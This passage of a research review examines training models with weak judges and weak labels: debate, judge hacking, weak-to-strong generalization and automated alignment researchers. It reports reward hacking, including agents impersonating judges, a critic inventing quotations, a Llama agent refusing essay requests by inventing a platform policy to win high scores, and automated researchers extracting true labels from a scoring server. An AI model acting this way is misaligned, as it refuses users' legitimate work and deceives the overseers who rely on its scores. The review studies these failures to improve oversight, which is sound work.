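Kenton and colleagues' remedy is a form of debate. The agent plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks privately and writes a solution. Bob reads the solution, thinks privately and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both roles share one set of weights, and each gets about half of every training batch. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's only purpose is to make her rewards more accurate.

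| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

The last column matters more than the two-point improvement because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when the agent's performance has peaked. With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

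Bob was instructed by default to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, but by the end he rarely did. Prompting him to argue against Alice led to the same behaviour. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem.

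The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that this caused Alice's accuracy to collapse. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict what an honest critic can say, which could matter when an error takes several paragraphs to explain. Kenton and colleagues think critics will hack the judge unless something constrains them.

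Adding a critic changes what the result shows about weak supervision, because the judge still makes the decision but much of the information now comes from a model as strong as the agent. Kenton and colleagues tested the judgement of this critic, Bob, separately by training it on correct labels. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. The strong model could evidently recognise more errors than it could get the weak judge to accept.

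Kenton and colleagues also tested an even weaker judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the agent hacked this judge faster than the normal one. A critique slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. The reply had made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

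The transcripts from these runs are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of her own. Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty matters little, because nobody will use his critiques after training. But if he can win by bluffing, he has less reason to search for real errors, and the judge may reject correct solutions.

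Several simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the agent hacked it faster. Asking the agent to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that stayed fixed while the agent trained gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone.

The two-point benefit is uncertain because it comes from three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, and the four differed in their word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling of 77.3% comes from a single run, so their estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap is rough.

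### Showing the judge only the answer

Alice's impersonation works only because the judge reads what she writes. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) removed most of the opportunity for such manipulation by showing the judge only the text inside answer tags. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger reasoning model, practised integration problems. The judge was GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the qualifying exam of an MIT integration contest. The agent scored 50% on the same exam before training and 67% afterwards, and was still improving when the researchers stopped training to save money.

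Integration suits a weak judge well because anyone who can differentiate can check an integral, even one that took ingenuity to find. The result is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to between three and four more correct answers. The agent had practised on variants generated from problems in the same exam, and GPT-4o, although worse at integration, was the larger model. There was also no comparison run with ground-truth or random rewards.

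Hiding the explanation doesn't prevent hacking by itself. Simonds and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter model judge its own answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four versions of the judge's instructions, and the model eventually found answers that exploited three of them. With the most explicit version, the model's accuracy rose by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the answers. The instructions mattered a lot even though checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. They had refined the instructions by measuring the judge's false positives, which required a formal checker.

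### Rising acceptance, flat accuracy

Wang (2026) reports much more pessimistic results in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judges came from several model families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning, and the reward was based on the probability it gave to "Yes".

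Before this training, the larger agent solved 61% of 200 held-out problems. In the table, "best gain" is its largest improvement at any point in training.

| Source of the reward | Best gain | Accuracy after 150 steps | Held-out answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.3 points | 47% | not recorded |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.7 points | 43% | 78%, 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3.0 points | 59% | 69%, 90% |
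| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.5 points | 44% | 65%, 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3.4 points | 61% | 66%, 78% |
| Correct answers | 5.5 points | 65% | not applicable |

None of the judges produced a clear gain, and the weaker ones made the agents much worse. The smaller agent did even worse, with its accuracy falling from 33% to 9% under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and to 2% under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

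The run with correct answers serves as a control. In Wang's test of the final agents on 500 problems, ground-truth rewards raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The same training method could therefore improve this agent, so its lack of a gain with the judges was caused by their rewards. Ground truth raised the smaller agent's accuracy by 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). This agent may not have been able to learn much in 150 steps from any reward, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about the judges.

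These agents wrote fluent solutions containing ordinary mistakes, without impersonating anyone. In one problem, the agent correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted wrong answers, the first error was most often a faulty plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). Preventing manipulation would therefore not have been enough, because the judges also missed ordinary mistakes.

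The improvement in Wang's results also depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. The figures above come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. During training, the agent samples tokens according to their probabilities. After 50 steps under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger agent's accuracy on sampled answers had risen by 23 points, from 33.5% to about 57%, but its greedy accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement was therefore sharpening, meaning that the agent became more likely to give answers it already favored. Ground-truth rewards had the same effect at this stage.

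Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models judged themselves. Zhou prevented Qwen3 models from reasoning at length and trained them on their own verdicts about GSM8K solutions. The share of solutions they passed rose from 72% to 94%, while their accuracy stayed at 20%. The new mistakes also fooled models from other families, and a strict panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them.

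One defence that did work was making the judge commit to its own answer before considering the agent's, which kept its false positive rate at zero. This judge resembles the one in the theory section that accepts only answers matching its own, and it has the same drawback of rejecting right answers to problems it can't solve.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the agent. Their results with a weakened judge fit this claim, but they also fit the simpler claim that a bad judge is easy to fool, regardless of the agent. Making a judge worse also widens the gap between it and the agent, so changing the judge alone can't separate the two explanations. If the gap matters, a judge that is reliable today will become unreliable as agents improve, but if the judge's own quality matters instead, a sufficiently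 good judge could remain useful for longer.

Wang tried to separate them by combining different judges with different agents. The quality of a judge is its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random right answer from the agent above a random wrong one. Its advantage over the agent is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the agent's accuracy before training. To measure hacking, Wang takes the wrong answers that the judge would initially have rejected and asks what share of such answers it now accepts. If the false positive rate rises from 27% to 86%, this *fooled fraction* is 59/73, or about 0.8.

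| Agent and judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's advantage | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, Qwen2.5 3 billion | 0.84 | 2.4 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 0.87 | 1.5 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion, Qwen2.5 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 1.8 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion, Qwen2.5 3 billion | 0.81 | 1.0 | 37 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion, Qwen2.5 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.3 | 21 | 0.97 |
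| 1.5 billion, Qwen3 0.6 billion | 0.70 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.98 |

Wang chose the first two rows as a test before running the second stage of the study. If the gap between judge and agent determined how long a judge lasted, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter one, because it had a larger advantage over its agent. Instead, the smaller judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner and much more thoroughly. The next two rows are a second such test, with the same result. In both tests, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer.

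Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its advantage. Only the first differs clearly from zero, but the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. There were only two agents, and for each, the advantage is the judge's AUC rescaled, minus a constant. Adding agents would therefore distinguish the effect of AUC from that of advantage better than adding judges would. A judge's quality also depends on more than its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final fooled fraction with the same agent was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

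Only the last row of the table has a judge smaller than the agent, and it can't show whether a weaker judge is easier to hack. The judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the agent 61%, so they were about equally good at the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge in the row above, the natural comparison, was already almost completely fooled, so a weaker judge could hardly have done worse. The smaller judge also had a slightly higher AUC, and so a slightly larger advantage by Wang's measure. The smaller judge came from a different model family and used a different prompt format, either of which could have affected the outcome.

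The study therefore suggests that when the judge is at least as capable as the agent, the judge's quality matters more than the capability gap between them. It doesn't test agents that are clearly more capable than their judge, which is the case that matters most for overseeing very capable systems.

### Reasoning judges and invented policies

Wang's judges answered without reasoning first. Judges that reason before answering are usually more accurate, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they also work better for training other models. The tasks were general requests with no correct answer, such as writing an essay. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model's scores were treated as correct. The stronger model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to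 9.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and score, and were then trained with RL to predict the scores. The judges then supplied rewards to three agents, including Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Agents' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
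|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed by the end |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with marking criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapsed by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by RL only | 85.1 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |
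| 8 billion, reasoning learned by RL only | 86.0 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |

The agreement scores, on which 100 is perfect, were a poor guide to a judge's value in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, but agents trained with the smaller judge earned far higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The agreement scores come from a fixed set of responses, whereas training pushes an agent toward responses that the judge handles badly.

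Liu and colleagues then read the Llama agent's responses. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the agent refused, claiming that the platform's policy prohibited writing text. It added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. Then it made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected roughly 100 examples, and the agent used this strategy in all of them. gpt-oss-120b gave the essay refusal 9 out of 9, even though its instructions warned about responses designed to win high scores, and more specific warnings didn't help.

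The strategy also worked on judges that weren't used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. On its creative writing tasks, the agent scored 89.6%, higher than Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5. Another Llama agent, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts. It invented extra requirements for the task and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's.

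So the small judge was a better trainer only as measured by a model that the agent had learned to deceive. By any ordinary standard, the agent got worse, because it refused to write essays. The result also gives little support to weak supervision, because the 4-billion-parameter judge had been trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a large share of about 164,000 examples. An ordinary Qwen3 judge of the same size, which also reasoned but lacked this training, produced very little improvement.

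Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the stronger model's reasoning to train agents well. But a judge trained to copy that reasoning may also have picked up the stronger model's weaknesses. An agent that learned to deceive this judge would then deceive the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, too, and its deceptive responses would be scored as successes. This would explain why agents trained by the other judges failed under gpt-oss-120b, since what fooled those judges didn't fool it. It is not the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled. To decide between these readings, people would have to rate the agents' responses at several points during training, before and after the refusals appeared.

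The finding is also a warning for debate research. For tasks without correct answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. GPT-4.1 was such a judge here, and anyone relying on its scores would have missed the failure.

### Why the results differ

The agents in these experiments had very different amounts to gain. Kenton and colleagues' agent had not yet been through RL, and ground-truth training raised its score by more than 10 points. Wang's larger agent could gain only about 5 points. With 200 test problems, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the test could hardly distinguish a judge that achieved half of the possible gain from one that achieved none. Wang's evidence that weak judges can do harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can't help. Kenton and colleagues, however, report no comparison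 of sampled and greedy answers, so part of their agent's gain may be sharpening.

The judges also differed widely in how much they wrote before reaching a verdict. Wang's judges gave a single token. Kenton and colleagues' judge wrote up to several thousand words and voted eight times, and agents hacked it faster when it couldn't reason. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason for about 43, 200 or 980 tokens, and agents hacked the 43-token judge most severely. But longer reasoning didn't make the judges safe, since the agents that learned to invent policies were the ones trained with judges that reasoned at length.

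Training length can change the conclusion too. In Wang's experiments, most judges were half fooled within 50 steps. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster, apparently because they discovered the refusal strategy. If the study had stopped at 600 steps, the results would have shown modest progress and no sign of the refusals. Simonds and colleagues ended their run while the agent was still improving, so nobody knows whether it would have learned to exploit GPT-4o with more training.

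The most favourable figure for a weak judge working alone, Kenton and colleagues' 72.6%, also depends on knowing when to stop training. They found each run's peak by comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones. This somewhat inflates every peak in their study, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. More importantly, a developer who needs a judge because the correct answers are unknown can't find the peak this way. Labelling a small sample by hand would help, but an estimate of the agent's accuracy from 200 labels has a standard error of about 3 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,000 labels, and the developer may need several estimates during training.

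Reading the agent's output takes less work and would have exposed several of these failures. A reader can tell without an answer key that an agent is impersonating its judge, refusing every request or winning almost every debate. But someone would have had to check the sum to catch the agent that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

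## Experiments that train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

When a weaker model labels a set of examples before training begins, it never evaluates the stronger model's answers, so the stronger model can't learn to fool it. However, the stronger model may learn the mistakes in those labels.

### The weak-to-strong design

The standard design for these experiments comes from Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They split each dataset in half, trained a small pretrained model on the first half with the true labels, and used it to predict labels for the second half, called *weak labels*. They then trained a larger pretrained model on the weak labels, and another copy of it on true labels to provide a performance ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

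The experiments covered 22 language benchmarks turned into yes/no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling on pairs of chatbot responses.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger agent on PGR | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest agents | Rises | Letting the agent overrule the labels |
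| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models were close in size | Falls | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little or none | Next-word training on the responses first |

The reward-modelling result matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people unless the methods improve. Training on next-word prediction over the responses, without using data on which ones people preferred, raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 points. In chess, a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one. This method helped the largest chess models, but it made little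 difference on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

PGR doesn't account for the agent's score before training, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels makes the agent worse. This happened in chess, where some large agents with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training than the same models did without fine-tuning, but still more than their supervisors.

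### Letting the agent overrule its supervisor

On the language benchmarks, the most effective remedy was a loss that partly replaces each weak label with the agent's own answer. Let $f(x)$ be the agent's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ the agent's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The *confidence loss* is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big).$$

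CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the agent's probability equals the target (the second term in the brackets). For the largest agents, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 20% chance and the agent gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the agent towards 20%, and so towards answering "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the agent keeps its answer and becomes only slightly less sure of it.

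With the smallest supervisor and the largest agent, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small agents, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because relying on its own answers helps an agent only if those answers are better than the labels.

The loss also uses information that doesn't come from the supervisor. The rounding threshold makes half of each batch come out as "yes", which suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing usually mattered little but made a significant difference in a few cases.

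### Copying the labels without the errors

Training on a weaker model's labels trains the stronger model to copy them, so it can outperform the weaker model only by failing to copy some of the wrong ones.

For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, and the agent reproduces 95% of the right labels but only 60% of the wrong ones. The agent is then right on 78.5% of questions, made up of 66.5% where it reproduces a right label and 12% where it departs from a wrong one. It still agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of questions.

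Burns and colleagues found this pattern in all three kinds of task. Agents agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the supervisors' errors. Larger agents copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit the labels. Agents also copied more errors as training continued. When the two models were far apart in size, the agent's accuracy at reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that point requires true labels.

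The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number, as the theory of weak labels predicts. In one test, Burns and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as a weak model's, and the stronger model trained on them became much more accurate than its labels. In another, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so that the stronger model could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to about 5% with it. This is a strong reason to doubt that the favourable results would carry over to human supervisors. A model trained on human writing may find human mistakes very easy to predict, whereas the GPT-4 models did not learn in pre-training to predict the mistakes of smaller models.

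### A mismatch between supervisor and data

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a common kind of patterned error. In one standard image dataset, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, and only 5% of the training pictures are exceptions. A supervisor trained on these pictures relies partly on the background, so its labels are least accurate for the exceptions.

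The gain from weak labels turns out to depend on how common exceptions are in three places: the supervisor's training data ($m_s$), the new data it labels ($m_n$) and the test ($m_t$). In the simplest case of their model, with unlimited weak labels and two models that represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the agent's improvement over its supervisor is proportional to

$$k + s\left[(m_t - m_s)^2 - (m_n - m_s)^2\right].$$

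$k$ is the number of background features the supervisor mixes into its predictions, and $s$ measures how sharply those features separate ordinary pictures from exceptions. If the new data has the same share of exceptions as the supervisor's training data, the last term is zero and the agent always improves on its supervisor. If exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the new data and 50% of the test data, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The agent then does worse than its supervisor whenever $s$ is more than 12.5 times $k$, and adding more weak labels doesn't help.

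Surprisingly, if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, giving it balanced data to label makes the agent's advantage smaller. The balanced data contains many more of the exceptions that the supervisor mislabels, so the agent has more chances to learn the mistake. Liu, Dong and Lei found this on four image datasets, with supervisors and agents drawn from five vision models. They recovered some of the advantage by retraining the agent on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss function that penalises disagreement with a wrong label less severely. This retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

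The finding applies directly to the situation weak labels are meant for. A supervisor normally learns from cases where the truth is known and then labels cases where it isn't, and there is little reason to expect the two sets to contain the same mix of cases.

### What the agent has to know already

If weak labels only draw out existing knowledge, a model without that knowledge should gain nothing from them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two language models saved at different points in pre-training, 154 of one and 317 of the other. They trained each copy, which had about 7 billion parameters, to predict which responses people prefer, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. The earliest copies did not outperform the smaller model, but later ones did, and their advantage eventually levelled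 off.

The experiment shows less than it seems to, because the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of each frozen copy. An early copy whose features contain no information about helpfulness would have done badly with true labels too. A more informative result is that copies did better with weak labels when a linear classifier could recover the right answers from their features more accurately. This accuracy predicted their success better than their general skill at predicting text did.

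Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels can also make a model's existing knowledge easier to extract. On a set of language benchmarks, a linear classifier trained on true labels predicted the right answer from a model's internal activations 72% of the time. After the model was trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, while a model fully trained on true labels was right 82% of the time. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained model's own answers, so the model's activations still contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

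These language models had probably seen many similar questions, with answers, during pre-training. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The stronger model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the true labels, a PGR of 42%. A model trained on weak labels can therefore use knowledge it acquired without ever seeing the task.

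### Automated researchers

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a much higher PGR from methods that AI systems had devised. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an older model with half a billion parameters, and the agent was the newer Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

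Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, each in its own sandbox, and shared their findings on a forum. They proposed methods, ran experiments and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached 97%, and the total cost was about $18,000.

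The published case studies don't describe that method, but they do describe five others:

| Method | PGR | Use of the weak labels | Use of the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 93% | To orient and weight the examples, and for a short first round of training | A "better response" direction in its activations, and the consistency of its answers |
| Label correction | 78% | As unreliable evidence | Its own preferences before training |
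| Label selection | 75% | Half of them | To find labels that fit how it groups examples |
| Confident labels first | 68% | All of them, starting with those the supervisor is surest of | Ordinary training only |
| Learnable labels | 62% | To train the models that write new labels | To relabel examples and find those it learns from |

*Consistency search* first looks inside the strong model for a direction that changes sign when the two responses swap places, as a preference should. It uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better", picking the end that agrees with most of them. It then briefly trains the agent on examples weighted by agreement between the direction and the weak labels. The last stage uses no labels and adjusts the agent to be confident and to prefer the same response whichever one comes first. The final prediction averages 16 agents, which usually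 raises accuracy whatever the labels, so some of the 93% may not come from the supervision.

*Label correction* combines the weak label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, the supervisor labels B as better, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right 60% of the time on similar examples. The odds in favour of A are then 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7, and the agent trains on a 73% probability for A. The estimate of the supervisor's reliability depends largely on how well its labels fit the strong model's preferences.

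### Hacks, transfer and the production test

The 97% is probably too high. The automated researchers could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test set. Some also tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and built the next one from it. Others extracted true labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

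The agents also found ways to do the maths and coding tasks without weak supervision. In maths, they chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. In coding, they ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually right. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks. A high PGR therefore does not prove that an agent learned from its supervisor. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

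Results on tasks the methods weren't developed on are better evidence. The human researchers applied two methods developed on the chat data to maths and coding, retuning the settings without changing the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 94% in maths and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code.

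Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried label correction on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of helpfulness comparisons. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this in its summary as a test of the most effective method, but the research post identifies the method as the one with a PGR of 78%, so the one with a PGR of 97% remains untested at that scale. According to the post, the base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

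### Did the gap close because of the weak labels?

Most of the recovered gap probably came from abilities the strong model already had. The two most successful methods in the case studies rely heavily on the strong model's own ability to judge which response is better. The two failures, the coding result and the production test, also fit this explanation because they occurred where the strong model had little useful ability to make that judgment.

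But the weak labels did help. A method that trained first on the supervisor's most confident labels reached 68% without using the strong model's own predictions. Of the four methods the human researchers tuned, the one that used no weak labels recovered at most 23% of the gap on the chat data. Nobody reports running the winning methods with shuffled labels, or with just enough information to pick the right end of the direction. Either run would show how much of the information in the supervisor's labels the agent needed.

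### Doing without weak labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. If $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$ and $D_{-i}$ is the set of all other labelled examples, it tries to maximise

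$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I,$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability, $\alpha$ is a weight and $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. Without the second term, the search sometimes gives every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The search starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise $U$, and occasionally others so as not to get stuck.

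The researchers then trained Llama models on these labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | True labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
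| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog task, so their labels would have been weak supervision, and the model did far better without them. Its own labels also beat those of GPT-4o, a model with much more training as an assistant. Accuracy can't fully explain these results, because equally accurate labels, made by adding random errors to the correct ones, worked less well than the model's own. A likely reason is that the mistakes in a model's own labels are ones it would have made anyway.

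In a larger test of the same approach, an assistant trained with a reward model built from Claude Sonnet 4's own labels scored as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they don't directly show which assistant people would prefer.

A model can label its own data only if it already has the relevant concept and the instructions are enough to identify it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that the apparently missing supervision comes from pre-training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this limit with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. When asked only which poem was better, the model did no better than chance, because nothing in the question pointed to the sun. Even poor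 labels could have helped here, because a supervisor that noticed the sun in 70% of cases and erred at random would have given the model a reason to consider it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) argues that the usual test datasets make label-free methods look better than they are. It introduces datasets in which some other feature stands out more than truth, one answer is much more common than the other, or some questions have no definite answer. No method tested was reliable on any of these three kinds of dataset, whether it used no labels or trained on true labels for easy questions in the hope that the model would generalize to hard ones. Combining the two approaches only partly helped.

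## Experiments that train on a weaker model's solutions, token probabilities and critiques

Besides labels, a weaker model can give an agent written solutions, the probability it assigns to each token, and comments on the agent's answers. Training on these may improve the agent, even though copying the weaker model faithfully would make it worse. A model that is worse on average may still solve some problems that the agent fails, write a good explanation when it can see the answer, or have learned something in its own training that would also help the agent.

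Almost all methods that train on a weaker model's solutions, token probabilities or critiques also use correct answers or worked solutions from elsewhere, so the weaker model is rarely the only source of new information.

### Solutions from a smaller model

Researchers had trained models on a smaller model's solutions before the current methods appeared. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that a small model needs less compute per solution, so it can generate more solutions within a fixed compute budget. After they discarded solutions with wrong final answers, training a bigger model on this larger and more varied set could improve it more than training it on fewer of its own solutions.

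In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train two models on each other's attempts at maths problems. Each model attempts every problem eight times, and a program compares the final answers with the correct ones. Each model then learns from all 16 attempts through a variant of GRPO.

Simply pooling the attempts would distort the scores, because GRPO rewards an attempt for beating the group average. A strong model's ordinary attempts would look good next to a weak model's. The method, called HACPO, therefore gives each model $k$ its own baseline:

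$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{nG}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{P_k}{P_j}\,R_i^{(j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $G$ is the number of attempts each makes, $R_i^{(j)}$ is the score of model $j$'s attempt $i$, and $P_j$ is model $j$'s accuracy on the current batch of problems. Suppose the larger model is right 60% of the time on the batch and the smaller one 30%. On one problem, the larger model gets four of eight attempts right and the smaller one gets two. The larger model's baseline is (4 + 2 × 2)/16 = 0.5, and the smaller model's is (0.5 × 4 + 2)/16 = 0.25. With plain pooling, both baselines would be 0.375.

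HACPO also gives less weight to a weaker partner's attempts. In this example, when the larger model is updated, they count half as much as its own attempts, and even less if the larger model would have been unlikely to write them.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter agent with a 1.7-billion-parameter partner. Before training, the partner averaged 33.8% on the same seven maths benchmarks.

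| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| RL on its own attempts | 57.8% |
| RL on twice as many of its own attempts | 57.5% |
| RL on pooled attempts, without the corrections | 52.6% |
| HACPO | 60.1% |

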